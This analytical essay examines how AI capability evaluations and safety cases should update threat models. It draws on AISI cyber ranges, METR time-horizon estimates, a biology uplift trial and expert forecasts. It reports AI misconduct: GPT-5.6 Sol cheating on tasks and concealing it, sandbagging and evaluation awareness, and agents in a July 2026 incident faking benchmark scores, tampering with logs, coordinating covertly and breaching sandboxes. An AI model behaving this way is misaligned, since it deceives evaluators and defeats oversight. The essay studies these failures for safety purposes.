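- **Recent updates.** The software dated from before September 2026.
- **Ordinary complexity.** The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

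A mistake in the set-up also weakened the test. In Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI explains that the models started with more access to internal systems than intended, though without login credentials. The result is therefore good evidence that the models could take over a hardened network from a foothold inside it, but weaker evidence that they could gain that foothold. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version, which is the right remedy because they correspond to different steps in an attack.

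The NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or that it could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports the NCSC's point that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. For a company with a good security team, the lack of defenders is probably the most important difference from the range. The range is more like a company whose network nobody monitors at night.

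The jump from no successes to a perfect record also makes early-warning thresholds harder to rely on. Zero Energy gave no warning if evaluators counted only complete solutions. They could have treated GPT-5.6 Sol's near-completion of the easier range as a signal to prepare, but that result didn't show how soon the Astra models would solve the harder one.

### When the score depends on what counts as cheating

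METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol concerned a different assumption, that a model could fully automate AI research. METR tests this indirectly by estimating a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. In January 2026, METR expanded its set of software tasks to 228, including 31 that would take a person eight hours or more.

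The method had worked fairly smoothly on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, found this in line with the existing trend, and judged the model a low-risk improvement for two threat models, automated AI research and "rogue replication".

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too often for that. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. The estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts:

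| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Each rule assumes something about what would have happened if the model had not cheated. METR's usual rule assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may underestimate the model's ability. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it never did. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

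The best rule for scoring cheating depends on the threat model. If the worry is that AI systems will do research without people, it's reasonable to score a faked result as a failure, because it isn't research. But if the worry is that a system will break through restrictions on a computer, some forms of cheating are direct evidence of the dangerous skill, and scoring them as zero discards that evidence.

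With a red line at 40 hours, as in the earlier buffer example, the decision would have depended on which estimate was used, because the first is well below the line and the other two are above it. All three are above that example's early-warning threshold of 6 hours 40 minutes, so any of them would have triggered the warning. METR had a usual rule before it saw the results, and it published the alternatives alongside, which is about as much as an evaluator can do once the data are in. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

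METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities. The judgement seems reasonable, but METR relied little on the test designed to check the assumption, and outsiders can't examine all the evidence it relied on instead. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says it did not change its conclusions at OpenAI's request, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

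### What a failure is worth if the model can hold back

Cheating makes a model seem more capable than it is. A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*. To do this, it would first have to recognise, or at least suspect, that it was in a test. This *evaluation awareness* can change a model's behaviour even when the model isn't trying to hide an ability. For instance, it might act more cautiously when a scenario looks artificial.

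Both problems weaken the evidence from a failure more than the evidence from a success. If a model takes over a network, it has shown that it can, provided it didn't cheat and the network was set up properly. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have had poor tools or not have tried.

Suppose evaluators think a model is equally likely to have a dangerous capability or to lack it. A capable model fails the test 5 per cent of the time by chance, and an incapable one always fails. After a failure, the chance that the model is capable falls from 50 to about 5 per cent (0.05 / 1.05). Now suppose that a capable model would also deliberately hold back 30 per cent of the time. It would then fail about a third of the time, and after a failure the chance that the model is capable would still be 25 per cent. A success would still show that the model is capable. Repeating the test doesn't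 help much if the model makes the same choice each time, even when automated trials are easy to run.

Tests of what a model *would* do can mislead whether the model behaves well or badly. It may behave well only while the scenario appears to be monitored, or behave badly because it has recognised the scenario as fiction and is role-playing.

By late 2025, AISI had found that models, even openly available ones several generations old, could subtly underperform when told to, but it had not found one doing so unprompted. An automated monitor searched more than 2,700 transcripts of AISI's past tests for reasoning about deliberate failure and found none, although in a few cases models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently. This is mildly reassuring about those models, but the monitor could find only intentions stated in the transcripts, and AISI acknowledges that models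 might have underperformed in ways that AISI could not detect.

Evaluators can also check a model's internal activity for signs of sandbagging. AISI trained programs called *probes* to do this. In small models, the probes worked well on both easy and difficult tasks, while monitors that read the model's output became less accurate as tasks got harder. Both methods were less accurate with a larger model on a complex task. Part of the difficulty is that models make more unintentional mistakes on hard tasks, and a monitor can misclassify these as deliberate. Evaluators most need these methods when testing for dangerous capabilities, which tend to involve the hard tasks where the methods are least accurate.

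A simpler check is to compare a new model's scores with its predecessor's. If the new model does worse on a dangerous task but better on similar harmless ones, someone should find out why. Another simple check is to train the model further on the dangerous task and see whether its score rises suspiciously fast. AISI says it often lacks the access needed for such training, so a developer that wants outsiders to trust a negative result should provide it.

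METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. Because OpenAI had caught the model cheating and concealing what it had done, METR thought OpenAI would probably also notice more serious tendencies. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. I think this is right, but it means that no test result would reassure a developer by itself, because a model that hid its misbehaviour well would produce the same transcripts as a well-behaved one. METR says evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems, which a traditional test before release doesn't give them.

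## How should a result change the threat model?

Someone paid for the test because they doubted a claim in the threat model. If the developer only records a pass or a fail and moves on to the next model, the threat model stays the same. The developer can revise it in five ways, and one trial can justify several of them.

| Change | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the probability of the tested assumption | The result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, or the reverse | After the Active Site trial, it is less likely that 2025 chatbots greatly helped novices in the laboratory |
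| Revise the baseline | The comparison group did better or worse than expected | More than half of the internet-only group managed cell culture |
| Split the assumption | People succeeded at one part and failed at another | "Chatbots can teach laboratory skills" becomes "chatbots give novices a workable plan" and "novices can carry out a workable plan" |
| Move to the next bottleneck | The model got past the tested step | GPT-6 Astra took over a hardened network that nobody was defending, so the next test adds defenders |
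| Drop the route | Every attacker on this route needs the step, and almost none could complete it | One trial will rarely justify this |

Evaluators easily overlook the baseline because it concerns people without AI. Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8 per cent of the internet-only group would complete the three core tasks, but only 6.6 per cent did. Anyone who used the assumed rate in a threat model should cut the estimated risk along that route without AI by about two-thirds, whatever they conclude about chatbots. The correction also affects how they interpret the next trial. If 15 per cent of novices succeed with a newer model, that is below the old baseline but more than twice the new one.

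An assumption is worth splitting when its parts will change at different speeds. In the trial's cloning task, for example, a better model could correct the participants' faulty plans as soon as it comes out, but it won't improve their manual skill. An evaluator who assigns one probability to both parts won't know how far to raise it when the better model arrives.

A result may also bear on threat models that nobody tested. In METR's account of the trial, a member of the research team treats it as informative about many of them, partly because models' benchmark scores seem to be highly correlated across subjects. This argument is weak because high benchmark scores did not translate into laboratory success in the trial. A correlation between benchmark scores therefore can't show that practical help would be correlated too.

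Gekker and colleagues recommend refining the threat models and the tests together, in rounds, because defining every threat model in advance is often not feasible.

### Meta's promise to look for the next barrier

Meta has made one of the clearest written promises to revise a threat model after a test. In version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) described each threat scenario as an essential part of the path to a catastrophe. If its model did not "uniquely enable" the scenario, that part was still a barrier, and Meta concluded that nobody could use the model to cause the catastrophe. If the model did enable it, Meta would pause development and take these steps:

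1. Reduce the risk with safeguards as far as possible.
2. Hold a new threat-modelling exercise to find out whether other barriers remain on the path.
3. If some remain, write new scenarios around them and test the model again.
4. If none remain, keep looking for safeguards and don't develop the model further until adequate ones exist.

This is a sensible way to move to the next bottleneck, since a model that gets an attacker past one barrier may still be no use if the attacker can't get past the next. But Meta would be looking for the remaining barriers after learning that its model had overcome the first, and while its product was paused. A team that wants to resume work on a product can nearly always think of one more barrier. Meta could reduce this problem by listing the later barriers, and the evidence for each, before the first test.

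The trigger was also narrow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 review that quotes Meta's framework, notes that "uniquely enable" defines risk relative to existing capabilities. If a rival's model could already do the same thing, the bottleneck would be gone, but Meta's model would not be uniquely responsible.

Version 2, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, commits the company to a new threat-modelling exercise when a model is likely to "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which is a lower bar than before. It also compares the model with what people could do without any general-purpose AI, so a rival's chatbot no longer raises the baseline. Under the table of thresholds, Meta can no longer return to a lower risk level by finding another barrier, and must validate its safeguards before it goes ahead. This closes the loophole, although Meta still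 decides what counts as a substantial contribution.

The December 2025 review scored Meta highest of twelve companies for risk modelling, at 41 per cent, but found that no company had committed to using red-teaming findings in its risk models. Meta's exercise, for example, starts when a model succeeds at a scenario Meta has already written down. Neither a surprising failure nor behaviour outside those scenarios would trigger it.

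### How far should one trial move a probability?

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change to a tested assumption:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result if the assumption is true, divided by its probability if the assumption is false.

Suppose that before the Active Site trial, an evaluator thought chatbots were equally likely to triple novices' odds of completing the core tasks or to make no difference. The trial had about 73 per cent power to detect a tripling, so it would miss one about 27 per cent of the time. If chatbots make no difference, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would find no significant difference 95 per cent of the time. The trial found no significant difference, so the likelihood ratio is 0.27 / 0.95, or about 0.28. The evaluator's odds in favour of a tripling were 1 to 1 and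 are now 0.28 to 1, which is a probability of about 22 per cent (0.28 / 1.28).

For a doubling of the odds, the power was only 36 per cent. The likelihood ratio is then 0.64 / 0.95, or 0.67, and the probability falls from 50 to 40 per cent.

| Assumption, starting at 50% | Power | After a null result | After a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots double the odds | 36% | 40% | 88% |
| Chatbots triple the odds | 73% | 22% | 94% |
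| Chatbots triple the odds, in a larger trial | 90% | 10% | 95% |

A significant result would have been much more informative than the null result, because a low-power test like this one often misses a real effect but seldom gives a false positive.

The conclusion also depends on the probability the evaluator started with. An evaluator who gave a tripling an 80 per cent chance before the trial would still give it 53 per cent afterwards, while one who started at 20 per cent would end at 7 per cent. They could agree on every number in the trial and still disagree about whether the assumption is more likely true than false.

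None of these figures is low enough to justify dropping the route from the threat model. Two more null results from similar trials would bring the 22 per cent down to about 2 per cent, but only if the trials didn't share a flaw. If all three gave participants too little practice with the models, the second and third would lower the figure much less.

### What the calculation leaves out

An evaluator who considers only two possibilities leaves out any effect in between. If the evaluator instead starts with a one-third chance each for no effect, a doubling and a tripling, the null result changes those chances to 51, 34 and 15 per cent. The chance that chatbots help at all falls from 67 to 49 per cent, a smaller drop than the one from 50 to 22 per cent with two possibilities. The power figures are also estimates, because Hong and colleagues calculated them from an internet-only success rate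 that rests on five people.

The calculation uses only the fact that the difference was not significant, and leaves out the counts (four successes with models and five without). If models made no difference, nine successes would split exactly this way about 25 per cent of the time. If models tripled the odds, that split would occur about 4 per cent of the time. Using the counts lowers the probability of a tripling to 14 per cent and of a doubling to 30 per cent, because the group with models did slightly worse.

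Other outcomes, however, suggest that models helped. People with models tended to get further through the work, and the pooled Bayesian analysis by Hong and colleagues gave a 78 per cent probability that models helped at all with the core sequence. But the 95 per cent interval for the increase in the success rate had an upper limit of 2.35-fold, below the increase of about 2.65-fold that tripled odds would mean. A reader who uses all of the trial's data should therefore doubt that models triple the odds of success but still expect them to help somewhat.

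The 22 per cent also applies only to the models of mid-2025. A null result can lose most of its value as newer models appear, even if no one finds a fault in it. Suppose a newer model has a 30 per cent chance (an invented figure) of having the ability if the older ones lacked it. The probability for the newer model is then 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.3, or about 45 per cent, which is nearly back to where the evaluator started.

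The last step is to put the new probability back into the chain. If chatbots triple the odds of success, about 17.4 per cent of novices would complete the work, compared with 6.6 per cent if chatbots make no difference. The expected success rate is 12 per cent if the evaluator is 50 per cent confident in the tripling, and 9 per cent if the evaluator is 22 per cent confident. The evaluator's confidence has fallen by more than half, but the estimated risk along this route has fallen by only a quarter, because some novices succeed without any help.

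### Forecasts made before the result

People who decide what a result means only after learning it can easily persuade themselves that they expected it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's companion study to the trial, Parry and colleagues avoided this by having 77 respondents predict the result in advance and say how various results would change their estimates of biological risk. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the result and one another's forecasts.

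| | Success with internet only | Success with models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst predictions, although the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Perhaps the virologists had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Even the superforecasters expected models to double the success rate.

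Respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3 per cent before the result and 0.2 per cent after it. Twenty-six of the 65 respondents lowered their estimate, 30 left it alone and nine raised it. By these counts, fewer than half lowered their estimates, although Parry and colleagues write in their summary that most forecasters revised theirs down slightly. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent.

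The respondents then considered a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent of novices succeeded with models and 5 per cent without (a fivefold uplift), 1.3 per cent if half succeeded with models, and 0.3 per cent if only 5 per cent did.

If somebody runs the 2026 trial and a quarter of novices succeed, anyone can use these answers to check whether the respondents raise their estimates as they said they would. Before paying for a trial, a developer could collect similar answers from its own staff and from outsiders to check that some plausible result would change their recommendations.

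### Why the outbreak estimate moved less

The median forecast for novices with models had been 27 per cent, about five times the actual figure, yet the median outbreak estimate fell by only a third. Parry and colleagues note that respondents made a larger cut to their forecasts of whether novices could build a virus from start to finish, a capability that most thought was strongly related to success in the trial. So respondents did treat the trial as serious evidence about skill.

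Much of the outbreak risk doesn't depend on novices' skill, though. The definition includes accidental releases from laboratories, and trained people can attempt an attack without a chatbot to teach them. The hypothetical answers give a rough idea of how much this matters. The estimates of 0.3 per cent at 5 per cent success and 0.7 per cent at 25 per cent success lie on this line:

outbreak risk = 0.2 + 0.02 × (percentage of novices who succeed with models)

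At 50 per cent success the line gives 1.2, close to the 1.3 that respondents gave. If the line is roughly right, 0.2 of the 0.3 per cent would remain even if no novice could do the work. A novice who could do the work would still face the other steps in the chain, so the second part of the sum rises slowly.

The answers are not fully consistent. Before the result, the median estimates were that 27 per cent of novices would succeed with models and that the outbreak risk was 0.3 per cent. When respondents were asked to imagine a trial in which 25 per cent succeeded, their median risk estimate was 0.7 per cent. A jump from 5 to 25 per cent within a year would be a sign of very fast progress, which could justify some of the difference. Many respondents may also not have connected the two estimates until they were asked to. The medians may also come from different people, in which case it's possible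 that no single respondent gave this combination of answers.

The range of outbreak estimates narrowed considerably in the second survey. Parry and colleagues interpret this as growing consensus, but respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial result, so some may simply have moved toward the group.

The median forecast for repeats of the trial was that 7 per cent of novices would succeed with models in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. Parry and colleagues point out that benchmark scores have been exceeding most forecasters' near-term expectations. So although respondents overestimated the 2025 models, these forecasts may be too low.

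### From benchmark scores to risk

Trials like this are rare, so people who estimate risk often have to start from benchmark scores. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate risk directly from such results. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if language models reached several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

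OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed most individual virologists on questions of that kind. A reader who took the forecast literally might have concluded that much of the fivefold rise in risk was imminent or had already happened. The laboratory trial then suggested that the same generation of models gave novices little practical help. The experts may have been right about the risk from models with *all* of the listed capabilities, or they may have assumed, as many people did, that a model able to answer such questions can also teach someone to do the work.

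Jackson and colleagues describe a step-by-step method, published in 2025 by Malcolm Murray and others, for linking benchmark scores to risk. The modellers choose representative scenarios and use historical data to estimate the risk without AI. Experts then judge how a given benchmark score would change each number in the scenario. For example, they might say that a model that solves half of a set of hacking puzzles would raise an attacker's chance of getting through one step from 20 to 30 per cent, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 22 to 45. The modellers turn each range into a probability curve. A computer picks a random value from every curve, calculates the total damage, and repeats this many times to produce a range of possible damage instead of a single figure.

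In a companion paper on cyberattacks, Steve Barrett and others used the benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench in this way. Their experts estimated changes in the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success at each step and the harm done. The method can therefore capture growth in the number of attempts, which a test of a single step misses.

The expert's judgement is the weak point. Evaluators design benchmarks to be repeatable under controlled conditions, while real attackers face defenders who respond, so an expert has very little data for judging what a benchmark result implies about a real attack. Jackson and colleagues describe relying on experts as partly a way to compensate for poor evaluations, and warn that it can shift the uncertainty onto subjective opinion without reducing it. They also found that few people know both the relevant field and how AI systems work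 in practice.

Some modellers have therefore used language models to simulate experts. The models are cheap and always available, and their estimates sometimes correlate closely with those of human experts. But estimates that agree with human experts' can still be inaccurate, as the virologists' forecasts show. Using language models to judge how dangerous language models are is also circular, and Jackson and colleagues expect this problem to become more serious if future models can infer what the estimates are for.

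Flood-risk modellers can compare their predictions with decades of floods. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, since none has happened, but Jackson and colleagues suggest that modellers could check individual parts of a risk model against randomised trials. If they write down the model's prediction for a trial before looking at the result, they can find out whether the model was wrong. If they add the result to the model straight away, the model will fit the trial automatically, and they will learn nothing about the rest of its numbers.

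The Active Site trial shows how useful such a check could be. A risk model based on the median forecast would have predicted an uplift of 15 percentage points, but the observed difference was slightly below zero. The sensible correction would be to lower the estimate for this step and widen the ranges for other steps where the same experts had estimated practical success from benchmark scores.

### What the Hugging Face break-in changed

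Threat models also have to change after events that nobody planned as a test, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, although it began during an evaluation.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the incident with two METR staff members, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents were working in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym. Within four hours, agents had developed a cheat that worked on the whole benchmark. They then spent days working together to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. They coordinated through an unauthorised shared message board.

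One of the two assumptions that failed was containment, the belief that whatever an agent does in a sandbox will stay there. Testing this on a single agent can badly mislead evaluators about a large group. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a way out. A test of one agent would almost certainly find nothing, but the chance that at least one of 1,200 gets out is about 70 per cent (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰).

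The other assumption was that agents act separately. If they can share what they find, the first agent to succeed can help all the others, and the group may manage something that no single agent would. A threat model that lists "an AI agent" as the actor should therefore be split into one version for a lone agent and another for many agents that can communicate. Evaluators should also treat runs as independent only if they have checked that the agents couldn't exchange messages. If the agents could, 1,200 runs may be closer to one large experiment than to 1,200 small ones, and the rule of three would make a string of failures look far more reassuring than it is.

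The break-in also weakened the assumption that a developer will notice such behaviour quickly. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier.

A single event can justify a large update if it contradicts a general assumption. One escape is enough to disprove "These sandboxes keep agents in", without a significance test. The break-in is much weaker evidence of how often agents would do this, because estimating frequency also requires the number of comparable evaluations in which nothing happened. The agents were also being tested on hacking, so the frequency might be very different for agents that answer customers' email.

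The agents also did not all behave alike. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, describes one that decided not to take part after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious. An estimate of whether "the model" would join an attack should therefore be a rate across many runs. For a threat model about groups, though, one refusal does little to reduce the risk if hundreds of other agents carry on.

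The agents' motive is harder to establish than their actions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relays OpenAI's first explanation, that the agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions. The later investigation put more weight on their efforts to fool the scoring program. A developer worried about theft would guard the answers, but one worried about agents fooling the scoring program would also need to keep them away from that program and its logs.

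Either motive fits what METR already believed. METR wrote in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to. It knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The break-in is an extreme case of overreaching to complete a task, and is not clear evidence that an agent has acted to gain long-term power. A developer should therefore raise its estimate of how far agents will go to pass a test by more than its estimate of how likely they are to seek power for its own sake.

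The evidence also has limits. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, according to the opening of their report, reposted by beSpacific (2026). They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. A commenter on LessWrong objected to the "extremely restrictive terms" of access. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers, to find out how the motives arose in training.

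A log is useful only if someone compares it with the threat model. Jackson and colleagues propose that the maintainer of a risk model list its assumptions, with the evidence for each and their confidence in it. The maintainer would then recheck the affected assumptions whenever there was a new attack, a much more capable model or a new evaluation result, without waiting for a scheduled review. For the sandboxes, the entry before July might have read "agents cannot reach one another", with a note of who last checked this and how many agents were running at the time.

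## What can a narrow result say about safety in general?

Developers run narrow tests, but the public usually wants to know whether the model is safe. Suppose novices using a chatbot all failed a harmless laboratory procedure. Getting from that result to "this model is safe" requires five inferences, each of which needs a premise the test didn't check.

| Claim | Extra premise | How the premise could be false |
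|---|---|---|
| Novices with this model failed these tasks | None, if the records are accurate | |
| This model cannot get novices through these tasks | The trial was large enough, and elicitation was adequate | More practice or better tools would have led to successes |
| This model cannot teach novices the dangerous skill | The tasks are a good proxy for the dangerous work | The dangerous work depends on a different skill, which the model teaches well |
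| This route is closed | Every attacker on the route needs the skill and has no other way to get it | Attackers can hire a technician |
| This model cannot contribute to a biological attack | The threat models include every route that matters | The model helps trained people, whom nobody tested |
| This model is safe | The same holds for every other kind of harm, and the remaining risks are acceptable together | The model is very good at cyberattacks |

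A claim may still be true even if a premise it depends on is false, because the model might be safe for reasons nobody tested. But a developer should stop at the last claim it can support, which for many tests is the second or third.

### The assumptions behind a negative result

Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions that evaluators make when they conclude that an existing model lacks a dangerous capability. The Active Site laboratory trial satisfies each only partly.

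Inferring general safety from a narrow result assumes, among other things, that evaluators have considered all the relevant threats, including any that the AI system could find but they could not. The trial covered only physical work, so it could not detect the large gains that novices made with similar models on computer-based biology problems.

Another assumption is that the proxy tasks are valid. A failure is reassuring only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. The trial does fairly well here, because people who can't build its harmless virus probably can't build a more difficult, dangerous one. But someone who failed in eight weeks might have succeeded with a year to practise.

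The last assumption is that elicitation was adequate. Participants took one short course and then used the chatbots mostly as sold. This is a reasonable approximation of an attacker who has just started using a chatbot, but a poor approximation of one who spends months learning to get good answers from it.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people. Evaluators can consult experts who know what attackers know. They can also have an advantage over attackers, because they can retrain the model and use a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. (A developer that publishes the weights gives up this advantage.)

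Narrow results are much more doubtful as evidence of safety when an AI system acts on its own. Such a system might find a route that no person has thought of, or do the dangerous task without using the proxy skill. Evaluators would also need to get close to the limit of what the system can do. AISI's cyber tests, where scores kept rising with more computing power, suggest that this limit is hard to find.

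A developer has to make seven assumptions to plan for its next model from today's results. Every example in the table except the last is invented.

| Assumption about future models | Example that would break it |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered the threats relevant to the next models | The threat model covers one agent, but the next model works in groups of a thousand |
| The tests measure the milder, early-warning capability | The test uses written questions, but the model is best at diagnosing problems from photographs |
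| The milder capability has to come first | A model learns a hard procedure from expert demonstrations without learning the easy one |
| Evaluators draw out the milder capability fully | A broken tool makes the model fail the early-warning test |
| The gap before the dangerous capability is large enough | One training run takes a model from below the warning level to the red line |
| The developer tracks everything that improves capability | Computing power triples, but the developer overlooks a new method that also triples efficiency, so effective scale grows ninefold |
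| Forecasts are accurate | AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would take over its hardened network, and two did |

Barnett and Thiergart argue that if a developer can't justify its assumptions, nobody should draw conclusions about the model beyond the specific tests. They still want developers to run the tests, because the results are informative. Their standard is strict, since nobody can prove that a list of threats is complete. I think it works better as a rule about wording than as a requirement to pass, so that a developer can claim only what its justified assumptions support.

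### What a failure and a success imply

A route is impossible if nobody can complete one of its necessary steps, but completing one step doesn't guarantee success because the others can still fail. In the four-step chain used earlier, the chance of success falls from 1.2 per cent to zero if the third step is impossible. If the third step always succeeds, the chance rises to 12 per cent, so an attempt still fails 88 per cent of the time.

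However, a failure to complete a step is harder to trust than a success. The most reassuring claim a developer can make about a route is that nobody can complete one of its steps, but that claim also needs the most support.

A general safety claim also requires that the evaluation test the right bottleneck. Suppose a trial correctly shows that a chatbot can't teach novices a laboratory skill, but attackers can hire a technician who already has it. If the chatbot also raises their chance of completing another step from 10 to 40 per cent, it makes success along the route four times as likely. The developer would then be wrong to conclude from the trial that attackers can't succeed this way.

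The same thing can happen when attackers use several models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people could misuse models together even when each was safe by itself, and warned that any new release could create new risks. An inability argument can therefore fail because of another company's product, even if the model it describes hasn't changed. Testing every combination isn't practical, since 20 models already form 190 pairs. A developer can at least repeat its most important tests with the best freely available model alongside its own, and state which one it used.

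### Writing the argument as a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The definition it quotes limits the claim to "a given application in a given operating environment", so even in this older tradition, a system is only called safe for a particular use and setting.

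*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) briefly sketches an inability argument in which the developer divides the main claim into red lines and provides evidence that the system crosses none of them. The sketch is an illustration, and the paper doesn't claim that such a case would be sufficient or sound.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out a much fuller version for cyberattacks. It has these parts:

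- **Claims** are statements about the system, such as "it cannot help an amateur attack a power grid".
- **Arguments** connect a broad claim to narrower ones. They either divide it into parts or replace it with a similar claim that is easier to test.
- **Side-claims** state what has to be true for an argument to work.
- **Evidence** supports the narrowest claims.
- **Defeaters** are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence.

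The table gives a simplified version of the template, from the broadest cyber claim to the test result.

| Claim | Side-claim that links it to the claims below | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Conventional and novel attacks together include all attacks | A novel attack does its damage before monitoring detects it |
| It poses no unacceptable risk through conventional attacks | The developer has chosen the right risk models | Some attack methods are secret for reasons of national security |
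| It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure | The proxy tasks and their thresholds are adequate | Evaluators chose tasks that the system does badly |
| It cannot do so on two sets of practice hacking challenges | The evaluation set-ups suit the risk model, and evaluators drew out the system's full ability | A state has better training data than the evaluators |

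The test result supports only the last row. To move up a row, the developer has to defend another side-claim, usually with expert opinion, outside review or experiments that measure how well people do unaided. A developer that concluded "no unacceptable cyber risk" directly from the hacking challenges would leave three rows blank, and a reviewer could see which ones.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their template. They assume without evidence that they have identified everything relevant about the proxy tasks and every important reason why a system might score below its ability. Nobody can test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so for these the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. They note that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product, and that monitoring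 may fail to catch misuse of an open model in time. The template does not cover the overall claim that the system is safe to deploy.

The weakest of their shortcuts seems to be the advice that developers test at least the "easiest" risk models, the ones that require the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that a system that can't enable a basic attack is unlikely to be highly dangerous elsewhere. But AI systems are uneven in their capabilities. The model in Google DeepMind's cyber tests, for example, was much better at avoiding detection than at exploiting weaknesses. A system could also fail to turn an amateur into an apprentice and still save an expert a great deal of time.

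Claims in the template are either true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could assign a probability to each claim and combine these to estimate how likely the whole case is to hold. If a safety case depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 95 per cent confident in each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰). In practice the claims won't be independent, since a team that misunderstands the attacker may choose both the wrong risk model and the wrong tasks. But the example shows why a reader shouldn't judge the whole case by its best-supported claim.

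### When the model passes

An inability argument fails once the system succeeds at the tasks, because its higher-level claims depend on the system being unable to do them. The system may still be acceptable, but the developer needs a different argument. Goemans and colleagues describe two. A *control* argument is that the system can't cause the harm with its safeguards in place, and a *trustworthiness* argument is that it could cause the harm but will consistently behave well.

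OpenAI had to make this change for cyberattacks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems. OpenAI therefore bases its case for release on safeguards, monitoring and the model's behaviour. Testing whether the model can break into a network no longer helps, and the developer needs different evidence, showing whether determined people can get past the safeguards and whether the model stays within its instructions when nobody is trying to misuse it.

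The same model can need different safety arguments for different threats. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 applies the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel weapons. Anthropic judges that the model has reached the known-weapons threshold, so its argument for that threat depends on safeguards. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of the novel-weapons threshold, so it can still use an inability argument there. That argument will fail if a later model reaches the novel-weapons threshold.

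### What developers report

A reader can check these inferences only if the developer publishes enough detail. STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for reports on tests of chemical and biological knowledge and skill. They cover the threat model, the construction and scoring of the test, elicitation, results, comparison with people, and interpretation. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The score measures only the quality of reporting, so a thorough report of a bad test can score well. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

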